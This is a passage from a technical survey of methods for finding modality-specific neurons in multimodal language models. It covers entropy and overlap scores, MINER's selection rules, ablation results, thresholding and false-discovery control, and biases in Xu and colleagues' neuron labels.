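The two scores still assign neurons differently. The distance from the average is the same for both modalities, so a neuron that fires only on images would score as high for text as for images. The margin credits a neuron only to the modality it responds to more strongly. In the culture experiments, the margin was better than probability and entropy scores at finding neurons associated with particular cultures. *Multilingual Emotion Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) also chose the margin over firing rate, entropy and mean difference, because intervening on the neurons it selected had stronger effects. Both searches had more than two categories, which makes the runner-up a stricter comparison than the average, so their results may not apply to a search with only two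 modalities.

None of these comparisons measures how much the model relies on a neuron. When Morcos and colleagues silenced units one at a time in a small network for recognising handwritten digits, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from silencing it was only 0.095. In their networks for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, it was −0.428, so the more selective units tended to matter less. They studied class selectivity in image classifiers, but a neuron can likewise respond strongly to a modality without being necessary to the model.

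### The entropy score

Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, introduced the score that much of the later work adapts. They wanted to find the neurons that language models use for a particular language, and worked mainly with the text models LLaMA-2 and BLOOM. They ran 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text per language through each model and calculated every neuron's activation probability for each language. The next step is to divide a neuron's probabilities $P_1, \dots, P_K$ by their sum, which turns them into shares $p_1, \dots, p_K$. The score is the entropy of those shares:

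$$E = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \ln p_k$$

Entropy is zero if a neuron fires for only one language and reaches its maximum, $\ln K$, if it fires equally often for all $K$ languages, so lower scores mean higher specificity.

The same calculation works for modalities. If a neuron fires on 60% of image tokens and 5% of text tokens, dividing each probability by their sum, 0.65, gives shares of 0.92 and 0.08. The entropy is 0.07 + 0.20 = 0.27 nats, and the maximum for two modalities is $\ln 2$, or 0.69.

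With two modalities, entropy adds no information to the selectivity index $S$. The larger share equals $(1+|S|)/2$, so ranking neurons from lowest to highest entropy is the same as ranking them from largest to smallest $|S|$. Entropy also loses the sign of $S$, which shows which modality a neuron prefers. Entropy becomes useful with three or more modalities. In a model that takes text, images and video, a neuron that fires equally on images and video and never on text has an entropy of 0.69, out of a maximum of 1.10. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) points out that a neuron shared by several languages still counts as specific to them if its entropy is low enough.

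The entropy also doesn't measure how active a neuron is. A neuron that fires on 0.6% of image tokens and 0.05% of text tokens has the same shares as before and the same entropy of 0.27. In a probing set of 1,000 captions with 40 tokens each, 0.05% is 20 tokens, so a phrase that occurs in a few captions could change the label. Tang and colleagues therefore took the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy and also required a minimum activation probability, set at the 95th percentile of all activation probabilities in the model. In LLaMA-2 70B this was 0.515, so a neuron had to be active on more than half of the tokens in at least one language.

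That demanding threshold makes sense for a property such as language, which every token of a text shares, and it would also suit a neuron that responds to image tokens in general. It would exclude neuron B and any neuron for doughnuts, because most images do not contain them. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) describes a later revision by Zhang and colleagues that accounts for firing rate by subtracting a multiple of the neuron's highest activation probability from its entropy. If the multiple is 0.5, the neuron with 60% and 5% scores −0.03 and the one with 0.6% and 0.05% scores 0.27, so the more active neuron now ranks as more specific.

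Tang and colleagues tested their neurons by setting their activations to zero. GPT-4 graded LLaMA-2 70B's answers to open-ended questions from 1 to 10. Silencing the Chinese neurons lowered the grade for Chinese answers from 4.30 to 2.46, while silencing random neurons lowered it only to 4.18. The effect was less language-specific for related languages. Silencing the Spanish neurons lowered the French grade from 4.19 to 2.57, nearly as much as silencing the French neurons, which lowered it to 2.50.

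They also tried two other scores on LLaMA-2. Computing entropy from mean activations instead of activation probabilities selected neurons that also affected other languages, such as Indonesian neurons that mattered for Spanish. Selecting every neuron that fired on more than 95% of a language's tokens produced no clear pattern by language, which is unsurprising because a neuron that is nearly always active in French is probably nearly always active in English too.

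### Visual domains in MMNeuron

In *MMNeuron*, Huo, Yan and colleagues (2024) applied the entropy score to the vision-language models LLaVA-NeXT and InstructBLIP, using visual domains instead of languages. They used questions about five kinds of image: everyday scenes, medical images, documents, driving scenes and remote sensing images (pictures of the Earth from above). They calculated each neuron's activation probability in each domain and selected the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy.

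The neurons they found are specific to a domain, not to a modality. Every input in their study combined images with text, so a neuron that fired on all image tokens and never on text would have roughly the same activation probability in every domain. The entropy of those probabilities would be near the maximum, so the method would classify the neuron as general.

In LLaVA-NeXT's language model, the number of neurons per domain ranged from 423 for documents to 2,120 for remote sensing. Silencing a domain's neurons throughout the model, including the image encoder and connector, usually had little effect on accuracy in that domain. The largest drop in LLaVA-NeXT was in remote sensing, from 42.5% to 38.5%. Accuracy on driving questions rose from 20.6% to 24.2%.

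Silencing the neurons probably did not cause the rise in accuracy on driving questions. Accuracy rose to the same 24.2% when the team silenced only the 13 driving neurons in the connector, which changed the final-layer token vectors by 0.0%. Accuracy on the benchmark may vary by several points between evaluations, in which case the 4-point drop in remote sensing is also weak evidence.

Huo and colleagues found a larger effect inside the model. Silencing a domain's neurons throughout LLaVA-NeXT changed the final-layer vectors by 17% to 50% of their length, while silencing equal numbers of random neurons changed them by 8% to 33%. Because accuracy stayed steady despite these changes, they concluded that the models do not fully use domain-specific information. However, almost all of the change came from the image encoder. Silencing the selected neurons in the language model alone changed the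 vectors by at most 0.10%, compared with 7% to 12% in InstructBLIP. The low-entropy neurons in LLaVA-NeXT's language model therefore had little influence on its output, even though they met the same criterion as the influential ones in the encoder.

### What a yes-or-no count leaves out

The entropy score uses activation probability, which records only whether an activation is above zero, not how large it is. For example, a neuron's activations might range from 3 to 5 on image tokens and from 0.5 to 1.5 on text tokens. These ranges don't overlap, but the neuron fires on 100% of both kinds of token, so its shares are 0.5 and 0.5 and its entropy is at the maximum. The score also ignores differences among negative activations.

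*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification* replaces the count with the overlap between two distributions. For each neuron, it makes a histogram of the activations in each language, then compares two languages by adding up the smaller of their two shares in each bin. The overlap is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions that share no bins. To use images and text instead of languages, suppose 10% of a neuron's image activations fall in a low bin and 90% in a high one, while 80% of its text activations fall in the low bin and 20% in the high one. The overlap is 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. With several languages, the method divides them into the two groups with the least overlap and selects the neuron if the overlap between each language in one group and each language in the other is small enough.

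On Llama-3.1-8B, the paper tested the selected neurons by replacing their activations with the average from the other languages and measuring how much worse the model predicted text in the target language. Per neuron, replacing those specific to one language hurt prediction 4.9 times as much as replacing Tang and colleagues' neurons on Wikipedia text, and 5.4 times as much on a second collection. The gap was largest for English, where silencing the neurons found by the entropy score did no measurable damage. The overlap method found English neurons that did affect prediction, including some that work in the negative activation range. Tang and colleagues had found only 836 English neurons in LLaMA-2 70B, against roughly 5,000 to 6,200 for each other language, and suggested that the model's dominant language needs fewer. The overlap result suggests that the entropy score may have missed some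 English neurons.

The overlap has not been tested in a similar way on modalities, where it could easily select too many neurons. Image and text tokens enter the backbone as different kinds of vector, so in the early layers many neurons may have activation distributions that barely overlap. A low overlap also does not show which modality the neuron is specific to.

The count also depends on where the researcher reads the activation. In the gated blocks of Llama-family models, SiLU's output has the same sign as its input, so the number of positive values there depends only on the neuron's own row in the input matrix. The block then multiplies this output by a second number, which may be negative, so a neuron that is strongly active before the multiplication can count as inactive after it. When the paper measured activation after the multiplication instead, the overlap method stayed selective,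 but the scores based on activation probability lost much of their effectiveness.

### The four stages of MINER

Huang and colleagues objected that earlier methods rely on activation probability alone, and that they treat each sample as belonging to one category, which doesn't work when a sample contains both an image and a question. Their own method, MINER, scores sets of tokens within each sample and has four stages.

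The first stage sorts the input tokens into text, image, video, audio and "special" template tokens. Huang and colleagues assume that attention moves information only within each of these sets. Their example is a question about a car's licence plate, which requires only a small part of the image. They also found that total attention was much higher within sets than between them on MSVD-QA, a collection of questions about short videos.

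That evidence is weaker than it seems. A video produces far more tokens than a question, and if the video comes first in a left-to-right model, its tokens cannot attend to the question. Most of the attention would therefore stay among the video tokens, however the model used the content. A small amount of attention can also carry the information that matters, as the attention-blocking experiment in *What's in the Image?* showed.

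For each neuron, the second stage calculates five numbers per set of tokens: activation probability, mean, maximum and the two attention-weighted means. It then takes a weighted sum of the raw values, so the largest one dominates. If mean and maximum each have a weight of one half, neuron B scores 0.08 + 4 = 4.08, and 98% of that comes from the maximum.

The third stage sums each neuron's scores over all samples and datasets, which gives one number per neuron and modality. Every sample contains text, but only some contain images or videos. Unless a researcher corrects for this, the text totals will be larger because they have more terms.

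**Selecting neurons.** The last stage picks the $K$ highest scores under one of four rules. Suppose that $K$ is 400 in a toy model with 10 layers and 4 modalities:

| Rule | Selection in the toy model |
|---|---|
| Uniform | 10 neurons for each modality in each layer |
| Layer-adaptive, modality-uniform | 100 neurons for each modality, from any layer |
| Layer-uniform, modality-adaptive | 40 neurons in each layer, for any modality |
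| Adaptive | The 400 highest scores anywhere |

None of the rules compares a neuron's score for one modality with its score for another. A neuron that is very active on everything will rank near the top for images, text and template tokens, and MINER will select it for all three. Huang and colleagues acknowledge such overlaps, noting that the final number of neurons may be smaller than $K$. Their "modality-specific" neurons therefore have high scores for at least one modality, but some could have a selectivity index close to zero.

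### What happened when Huang and colleagues silenced the neurons

The falls in average performance after the team set 2% of the neurons to zero, from 0.56 to 0.24 on Qwen2-VL and from 0.69 to 0.31 on Qwen2-Audio, are the lowest values from many attempts. Every combination of probing datasets gives a different set of neurons, and the researchers tried all 15 combinations of four datasets on Qwen2-VL. Besides MSVD-QA, these were TextVQA (questions about writing in images), COCO captions and MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions in text only). This is a selection of the results:

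| Datasets used to select neurons | TextVQA | MMLU | MSVD-QA | Average of six measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No neurons silenced | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| TextVQA | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.36 |
| COCO | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.36 |
| MMLU | 0.87 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| MSVD-QA | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| MMLU and MSVD-QA | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| COCO and MSVD-QA | 0.85 | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
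| All four | 0.82 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.46 |

Three of the six measures grade COCO captions, so captioning counts as much in the average as the other three tasks combined. The neurons from TextVQA lowered the average to 0.36, mainly by lowering the caption scores. One measure of similarity to the reference captions fell from 0.79 to 0.18.

The choice of data affected the results more than one would expect if the method were finding a fixed group of neurons. Disabling neurons selected with MSVD-QA damaged performance on TextVQA far more than disabling those selected with TextVQA itself. Adding COCO to MSVD-QA for selection removed nearly all of the damage on MSVD-QA, raising the score from 0.32 to 0.52. This fits Huang and colleagues' suspicion about COCO's repeated prompt, and they attribute the better text neurons from MSVD-QA to its varied questions. More data did not reliably help, since neurons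 selected with all four datasets did less damage than those selected with TextVQA alone.

On Qwen2-Audio, silencing neurons selected on MMLU, which contains no audio, gave the lowest average. It lowered the speech recognition score on LibriSpeech from 0.94 to 0.53. Silencing neurons selected on LibriSpeech lowered that score only to 0.85, but it reduced accuracy on MMLU from 0.40 to 0.01. Guessing among four options would give about 0.25, so the model had probably stopped producing usable answers. Because the team silenced the neurons of every modality together, these drops don't show whether any of the neurons are specific to one modality.

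Huang and colleagues also compared the scores and selection rules. Their table appears to concern TextVQA, since the accuracy with random neurons silenced is about 0.90, the same as the undamaged model's accuracy on that benchmark. The main part of it is:

| Score | Uniform | Layer-uniform, modality-adaptive | Layer-adaptive, modality-uniform | Adaptive | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
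| Activation probability | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Mean | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Maximum | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Attention-weighted mean | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Half mean, half maximum | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.17 | 0.90 |
| All five, equal weights | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Silencing the neurons chosen by activation probability had almost no effect on accuracy, which supports Huang and colleagues' objection to that score. But most of the alternatives had little more effect. Of the 40 settings with a real selection rule, 28 left accuracy at 0.85 or higher, and only three took it below 0.80. Using all five scores with equal weights under the adaptive rule was indistinguishable from silencing random neurons. Huang and colleagues judge the layer-adaptive, modality-uniform rule the most effective, and it did give the lowest accuracy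 in several rows.

The adaptive rule reduced accuracy to 0.17 with the combined mean and maximum, but only to 0.89 with the mean alone and 0.85 with the maximum alone. No other rule took the combination below 0.81. A better score should not produce such an isolated drop. This setting may have happened to select a few neurons on which the whole model depends, like the five in Llama-3-8B with extreme activations on the start token. MINER would give such neurons very high scores, because it takes the maximum over a separate set of template tokens. Restoring the selected 2% of neurons a few at a time would be an easy way to check whether they include such neurons in Qwen2-VL.

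Silencing 1% of the neurons had little effect, and silencing 5% almost destroyed the model's performance, so the team masked 2%. Fixing the selected neurons at a slightly negative value instead of zero made performance worse, but doing the same to random neurons did not.

Most of the neurons Huang and colleagues selected were in the early layers, with a small group in the last ones, and they conclude that the modalities mainly converge in the lower layers. The scores do not quite establish this, because typical activation sizes can differ between layers, and comparing raw scores across layers favours those with larger activations. Jin and colleagues avoid this problem by normalising within each layer, but their scores then cannot show which layers contain more visual or text neurons.

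## Turning scores into labels with thresholds

A score such as the selectivity index ranks neurons, but labeling some of them "visual" requires a threshold. Researchers may use a fixed score, a percentile or a fixed number of top-scoring neurons, or they may test each neuron's score against chance. This choice largely determines how many neurons get each label, so the proportions reported in two studies are comparable only if the studies used comparable thresholds.

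### Fixed values and percentiles

Zero is a common fixed threshold, and a natural one because the usual activation functions suppress negative inputs. *Blessing of Multilinguality* (2025), which studies prompts containing worked examples in several languages, counts how often each neuron's activation is above zero. The effect of any other threshold depends on the neuron's scale. A threshold of 2 excludes every activation of a neuron that never exceeds 1.5, but it is low for a neuron that often reaches 40.

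Neurons' activations differ in scale, so a researcher can give each neuron its own cut-off, such as the 99th percentile of its activations over the whole probing set. Every neuron then exceeds its cut-off on 1% of tokens, and the researcher checks whether those tokens are mostly image or text. However, this is also true of a neuron that does nothing useful, so the method can label that neuron too.

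A percentile can also apply across neurons. Tang and colleagues, for example, selected the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* sets its overlap limit by percentile because typical overlaps differ between models. A percentile keeps the number of selected neurons steady from model to model, but it assumes that the models have similar shares of selective neurons. In LLaVA 1.5 7B, a 1% rule returns about 3,500 neurons even if the scores are random noise.

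Huo and colleagues combined a percentile threshold with a fixed one. They selected the neurons with the lowest 1% of entropy scores, then assigned each neuron to every visual domain where its activation probability exceeded a fixed value. Under this rule, a neuron can belong to several domains, or have low enough entropy but belong to none.

### Top-ranked neurons in each layer or the whole network

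Choosing the top $k$ neurons fixes the number in advance, and researchers must decide whether to rank them within each layer or across the network, as in Huang and colleagues' selection rules for MINER. Suppose one layer has scores of 9, 8, 7 and 2, and another has 3, 2, 1 and 0.5. The top four overall are 9, 8, 7 and 3. The top two per layer are 9, 8, 3 and 2, which drops the first layer's 7 and keeps the second layer's 2. Ranking by layer helps keep layers with larger activations from dominating the list, but it hides any real difference between layers.

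*Disentangling Language and Culture for Evaluating Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) keeps the five highest-scoring neurons in each layer. It also tested ranking neurons over the whole network, and chose the rule that worked best in its experiment. Choosing the best of several rules favours those that benefited from chance, so the chosen rule needs testing on data not used to choose it.

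Sorting every neuron in the network for every token is slow. *Do LLMs Signal When They're Right?* (2025) therefore takes the 64 highest-scoring neurons in each layer and then the top 500 of those. In a 32-layer model, the second step sorts 2,048 candidates. The result differs from a full ranking only if more than 64 of the true top 500 are in a single layer.

A cumulative cut-off lets the number of selected neurons vary. *Blessing of Multilinguality* compares a top-percentile cut-off with a cumulative one, which adds neurons from the highest count down until they account for a chosen share of the total. With a share of 80%, the rule selects two of four neurons if their counts are 50, 30, 15 and 5, but all four if each has a count of 25. Jin and colleagues use the same kind of rule, also at 80%, in *NeuPAT*, so the size of each group depends partly on how unevenly the scores are spread.

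A finding can weaken when the cut-off includes more neurons. For each task, *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) selected the 0.1% of neurons with the highest estimated influence on the output. It measured the overlap between two tasks as the number of neurons selected for both divided by the number selected for either. Averaged over six models, tasks from the same domain overlapped more than tasks from different domains. When the paper repeated the analysis at four cut-offs, overlap within domains was 5.4 times the overlap across domains at the top 0.05%, but only 1.4 times at the top 5%.

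The difference remained significant at every cut-off in a test that shuffled the domain labels 10,000 times. Part of the decline is arithmetic, because larger sets overlap more by chance. Two random selections of a share $f$ of all neurons have an expected overlap of about $f/(2-f)$, which is 0.025% for the top 0.05% and 2.6% for the top 5%. The paper attributes the rest to less specialised neurons entering the larger sets. Repeating an ablation at several cut-offs similarly checks whether a finding depends on one choice of cut-off.

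### Testing against a null distribution

None of these cut-offs shows how often a neuron without a preference would be labelled by chance. Estimating that requires a null distribution, the scores that would occur if the neuron responded equally to both modalities. The p-value is the share of that distribution at least as extreme as the real score.

For a probing set of image-caption pairs, the researcher can build the null distribution by flipping signs at random. The first step is to calculate, for each pair, the share of image tokens on which the neuron fires minus the share of text tokens on which it fires. The neuron's score is the average of these differences. The researcher then flips the sign of each difference at random, recalculates the average, and repeats this 10,000 times. If 30 of the resulting averages are at least as far from zero as the score, the p-value is about 0.003. The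 test is approximate because chance differences are not exactly symmetrical when the two modalities have different numbers of tokens, but it is better than shuffling individual tokens because it keeps each pair's tokens together.

Shuffling tokens treats neighbouring tokens as independent. For example, in 1,000 image-text pairs with 576 image tokens and 40 text tokens each, a neuron might fire on 10% of the image tokens and 10.5% of the text tokens. If all 616,000 tokens were independent, this difference would have a p-value of about 0.001, although the selectivity index is only −0.02. Most neurons probably have some small difference between the modalities, which will become statistically significant with a large enough probing set. A useful test therefore also requires a minimum preference size.

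Neuroscientists face the same problem when they search for neurons whose activity follows an animal's behaviour. *INTENSE* (2026), a method for finding such neurons in recordings from mice, checks its own error rate on data in which any apparent link must be false. One version of the check shifts the behavioural record by 25% to 75% of its length, wrapping the end round to the start, which preserves the patterns within each record but breaks the alignment between them. Another pairs one mouse's brain activity with a different mouse's behaviour. At a p-value threshold of 0.001, a sound test should find about one false link per 1,000 neuron-behaviour pairs, so a higher count indicates a fault in the test. The method also requires the association to be at least 0.04 bits of information stronger than chance would give.

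### False discoveries among 352,256 neurons

A well-calibrated test still makes many errors when it is run on every neuron. If no neuron in LLaVA 1.5 7B had a preference, a test with a 5% false positive rate would still label about 17,600 of its 352,256 neurons. If 10% of the neurons had a preference and the test detected 80% of those, it would label about 28,200 neurons correctly and about 15,900 wrongly, so 36% of the labels would be false.

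The strictest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the error rate by the number of tests, so each neuron would need a p-value below 0.00000014. This keeps the chance of any false label under 5%, but it discards many neurons with real preferences.

The usual alternative is to limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of labels that are wrong:

$$\text{FDR} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\text{number of false labels}}{\text{number of labels}}\right]$$

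The false discovery rate is the expected share of labels that are wrong, with the share counted as zero if there are no labels. *NeuCEPT* (2022), a method for finding the neurons critical to a network's predictions, uses this rate to guarantee a level of precision, since precision is one minus the false discovery rate.

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure limits the rate to a chosen level $q$. The researcher sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank $i$ at which the p-value is at most $iq/m$, and labels every neuron up to that rank. Here is an example with ten neurons and $q$ = 5%:

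| Rank | p-value | Limit ($iq/m$) | Labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.010 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.015 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.020 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.021 | 0.025 | Yes |
| 6 | 0.040 | 0.030 | No |
| 7 | 0.045 | 0.035 | No |
| 8 | 0.200 | 0.040 | No |
| 9 | 0.500 | 0.045 | No |
| 10 | 0.800 | 0.050 | No |

Without a correction, seven neurons would pass at 5%. Bonferroni would allow only the first two.

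The procedure's guarantee holds if the tests are independent or depend on each other in certain positive ways. Neurons in one network process the same tokens, so their scores are related, but not necessarily in those ways. A stricter version that allows any kind of dependence divides $q$ by $1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/m$. For 352,256 neurons that sum is about 13.3, so a $q$ of 5% becomes about 0.4%.

The number of shuffles also matters because it sets the smallest possible p-value, which is about 0.0001 for 10,000 shuffles. At $q$ = 5%, the procedure can label neurons with that p-value only if at least 705 of them reach it. Getting below the Bonferroni limit would take about seven million shuffles, though each shuffle can reuse the recorded activations.

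A single analysis of all neurons also ignores what the researcher already knows about them. In *False discovery rate regression*, Scott, Kelly and colleagues (2013) looked for pairs of neurons in the visual cortex that fire together more often than chance predicts. They treated each result as coming from either a null group or a signal group, and used other information about the pair to adjust the probability of each group. Their method found roughly 50% more synchronous pairs than a standard analysis.

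In a language backbone, the layer could play that role. Suppose a certain score is ten times as likely for a visual neuron as for one without a preference. A neuron with that score has a 19% chance of being a false discovery in a layer where 30% of neurons are visual, and an 83% chance in a layer where 2% are. The same cut-off would therefore produce mostly correct labels in the first layer and mostly wrong ones in the second.

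### How Xu and colleagues labelled LLaVA's neurons

Xu and colleagues used fixed values and counts, with no null distribution. From the 23,000 image-text pairs they ran through LLaVA 1.5 7B, they kept the 50 samples on which each neuron reached its highest activations, about 0.2% of the total. They then placed each sample in one of four classes:

| | More than 2 text tokens above 3 | 2 or fewer text tokens above 3 |
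|---|---|---|
| **More than 4 image tokens above 2** | Multimodal | Visual |
| **4 or fewer image tokens above 2** | Text | Unknown |

A neuron's probabilities of being visual, text, multimodal or unknown are the shares of its 50 samples in each class. If 32 samples are visual, 5 text, 10 multimodal and 3 unknown, the probabilities are 0.64, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.06. These describe only the neuron's strongest responses. Its more common, medium activations can be quite different, as with Goh and colleagues' "Ghana" neuron in CLIP.

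The following shares of neurons had a probability above 80% for one class:

| Class | LLaVA 1.5 7B | InternVL 2.5 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Visual | 5.4% | 8.6% |
| Text | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Multimodal | 5.5% | 3.5% |
| Unknown | 5.7% | 12.8% |
| No class above 80% | 69.2% | 69.5% |

In LLaVA, that makes about 19,000 visual neurons, 50,000 text neurons and 19,400 multimodal ones. More than two thirds of the neurons in both models fall into no class, so the percentage of a network reported as visual depends heavily on the 80% threshold. The probabilities are also imprecise because each comes from 50 samples. If those samples were a random draw from a neuron's strong responses, an observed share of 80% would have a 95% confidence interval of about 67% to 89%.

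Text neurons outnumber visual neurons in LLaVA, while the reverse is true in InternVL. The difference could come from the models themselves, but the cut-offs may also contribute. Five image tokens are a smaller share of the input in a model that divides an image into more tokens, and an activation of 2 may be typical in one model and rare in another.

The pruning experiment, in which removing unknown neurons did less damage than removing random ones, used a lower threshold. It removed all of the neurons with at least a 60% probability of being unknown, about 51,000, while only about 20,000 are above 80%. Testing the 80% group would have matched the shares above more closely, because the larger group includes neurons with up to 20 of their 50 samples in other classes.

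Xu and colleagues illustrate a text neuron in layer 8, a visual neuron in layer 27, and multimodal neurons in layers 21, 29 and 31. These examples are too few to show how common each type is in each layer.

### Explaining the labelled neurons

Xu and colleagues used GPT-4o to find out what the labelled neurons respond to, automating work that the CLIP researchers did by eye. For each neuron, they gave GPT-4o several of the samples that activated it most strongly. They wrote text as pairs of tokens and activations, and covered images with a mask that was more transparent where the neuron was more active. GPT-4o then wrote a short explanation, such as "concept related to lamps". They had first tried giving GPT-4o each image as a list of numbered codes with activations, but it could not learn what the codes meant from a few examples.

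The second step checks whether the explanation predicts the neuron's activity. For images, Grounded SAM 2, a segmentation program, marks the regions that match the explanation. Those regions get a simulated activation of 1, and the rest get 0. For text, GPT-4o reads the explanation and estimates an activation for each token. The score is the correlation between simulated and real activations, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no linear relationship.

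Average scores were between 0.160 and 0.240. A correlation of 0.24 means that the simulated values account for about 6% of the variance in the real ones, so the explanations may capture only a little about these neurons. The image scores are also limited because a mask of ones and zeros cannot reproduce differences in activation strength within an object, even if the explanation is right. A low score could come from a poor explanation, a crude simulator or a polysemantic neuron.

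### Raw or rescaled activations

What the thresholds of 2 and 3 mean depends on the scale of the activations, which Xu and colleagues do not specify when they define the rule. An appendix describes using each neuron's maximum to rescale its activations to run from 0 to 10, but as part of the explanation step.

If the thresholds apply to rescaled values, a strongly active image token is one above 20% of the neuron's maximum, and a strongly active text token is one above 30%. If they apply to raw values, the same numbers are absolute levels. Consider two invented neurons:

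| | Neuron D | Neuron E |
|---|---|---|
| Activation on relevant image tokens | 1.2 on 50 tokens | 5 on 100 tokens |
| Highest activation | 1.5 | 40, on one token |
| Relevant image tokens after rescaling | 8 | 1.25 |
| Label with raw thresholds | Unknown | Visual |
| Label with rescaled thresholds | Visual | Unknown |

Both neurons are silent on text, but the two readings give them opposite labels.

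The published examples fit the reading that the thresholds apply to rescaled activations. Their captions give maximum activations on the 0 to 10 scale: the text neuron reaches 1 on image tokens and 7 on text tokens, the visual neuron reaches 8 and 0, and the multimodal neurons all exceed 2 on images and 3 on text. However, applying the thresholds to raw activations could have given these few neurons the same labels. Anyone repeating the method should state which scale they use and check how many labels change under the other one.

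On either scale, the count requirement excludes neurons that fire on very few tokens. A neuron with an enormous activation on only the start token would be labeled "unknown", although such neurons are among the most important in Llama-3-8B. The rule could also miss a neuron that fires on the first word of each sentence if the description has only two sentences.

### How token counts bias the labels

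For a text of 100 tokens, the rule of more than four image tokens and more than two text tokens requires a neuron to be active on a larger share of the text than of the image. LLaVA 1.5 has 576 image tokens, so the minimum of five is 0.9% of the image tokens, while the minimum of three text tokens is 3% of the text.

Suppose a neuron has no preference and passes the activation threshold on 1% of tokens in each modality, independently, with 576 image tokens and 100 text tokens per sample. The expected number of passes is 5.76 on the image and 1 on the text. When passes are rare and independent, the Poisson distribution gives the probability of seeing exactly $j$ of them when the expected number is $\lambda$:

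$$P(j) = \frac{e^{-\lambda}\lambda^{j}}{j!}$$

The probabilities of 0 to 4 passes on the image sum to 0.318, so the image passes the count threshold 68.2% of the time. For text, the probabilities of 0 to 2 passes sum to 0.920, so the text passes 8.0% of the time. The sample is labeled visual when the image passes and the text does not, which has probability 0.682 × 0.920, or 63%. The same method gives 29% for unknown, 5% to 6% for multimodal and 3% for text.

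The label of this kind of neuron also changes with how often it is active:

| Share of tokens above the threshold | Visual | Text | Multimodal | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 16% | 1% | Under 1% | 82% |
| 1% | 63% | 3% | 5% | 29% |
| 2% | 67% | Under 1% | 32% | 1% |
| 5% | 12% | Under 1% | 88% | Under 1% |

As a neuron with no modality preference becomes more active, its most likely label changes from unknown to visual to multimodal, and is never text. This bias is therefore unlikely to explain the large share of text neurons in LLaVA, but it could explain some of the visual and multimodal neurons.

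Choosing the 50 strongest samples adds to the bias. For a neuron with no preference, the highest activation in a sample has an 85% chance of being on an image token, because 576 of the 676 tokens are image tokens. Each selected sample therefore has at least one strong token, usually in the image. Allowing for this raises the visual share at a 1% pass rate from 63% to about 72%.

The 80% bar removes many of these errors, but not all. A neuron that passes on 1.5% of tokens gets a visual label on 75% of random samples, so it would have more than 40 visual samples out of 50 by chance about 18% of the time. With 40 text tokens instead of 100, it would get a visual label on 91% of samples and would usually clear the bar. Xu and colleagues therefore reduce these errors by using detailed descriptions, which are longer than ordinary captions.

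### Correcting the bias

Researchers can use rates instead of counts, so that the same share of tokens must be active in each modality. If that share must exceed 1%, a neuron needs at least 6 active image tokens or at least 2 active text tokens. The neuron that passes on 1% of tokens would be labeled visual on 38% of samples and text on 13%. These labels are more balanced, but the 100 text tokens give a noisier estimate of the rate than the image tokens do. Pooling the 50 samples before calculating rates gives 28,800 image tokens and 5,000 text tokens, so both rates should be close to 1%.

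Another correction uses the null distribution to set a separate minimum count of active tokens for each modality. For the same neuron, at least 11 image tokens pass the threshold in 3.3% of samples, and at least 4 text tokens do so in 1.9%. With these minimums, the rule leaves the neuron unlabelled on about 95% of samples. The minimums depend on how often a neuron is active, so using the same activation threshold for all neurons would require minimums that differ between them. If each neuron's threshold is its own 99th percentile, a neuron with no preference passes on 1% of tokens by construction, and one pair of minimums works for the whole network.

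These calculations wrongly assume that tokens are independent. A doughnut covers several neighbouring patches, so a doughnut neuron's strong activations come in clumps. Suppose each clump is 6 tokens, with the same average of 5.76 strong tokens per image. Reaching 11 strong image tokens then takes at least two clumps, and the chance of that is 25% instead of 3.3%. A limit that assumes independence would therefore produce many more false labels than intended. Attention from the text to an earlier image also makes text activations depend on the image, which inflates the multimodal class.

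Flipping signs for whole pairs handles clumps better because it keeps each image's tokens together. A control like the mouse swap in *INTENSE* can also test a finished rule. The researcher takes two unrelated images and treats all 576 tokens of one as "image" and a 10 × 10 block of the other as "text". Both sets of tokens come from images, so any systematic preference must come from the rule. If the rule labels many more neurons visual than text, the excess is a direct estimate of its bias, including the effect of clumping in real images.

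## Scoring neurons by what they contribute to the output

A neuron can be strongly active on image tokens and still make no difference to the model's answer. *From Heads to Neurons* (Wang, Hu and Jiang, 2026), which searches for the neurons that matter to particular tasks, gives three reasons why ranking neurons by activation produces false positives. A strongly active neuron may respond to several unrelated things, lower the score of the right answer, or write information that later attention steps filter out.

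*Finding and Editing Multi-Modal Neurons in Pre-Trained Transformers* shows that ranking neurons by activation and ranking them by contribution to the output can pick out very different neurons. When LLaVA was given a photograph of a church in the snow, the three neurons with the highest activations at the last token promoted punctuation marks, digits and fragments such as "arin" and "dy". The three neurons that contributed most to the word "church" promoted "church", "religious", "Luther" and closely related words.

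### From a neuron's column to a word

After the final layer, a language model multiplies the last token's vector by the unembedding matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The dot product of this vector with $u_t$, the row for token $t$, is the score, or logit, of token $t$. Softmax then turns all the scores into probabilities.

A neuron with activation $h$ and column $c$ adds the vector $hc$ to the token it processes. If nothing changed that vector on its way to the output, the neuron would add this much to the score of token $t$:

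$$s_t = h\,(c \cdot u_t)$$

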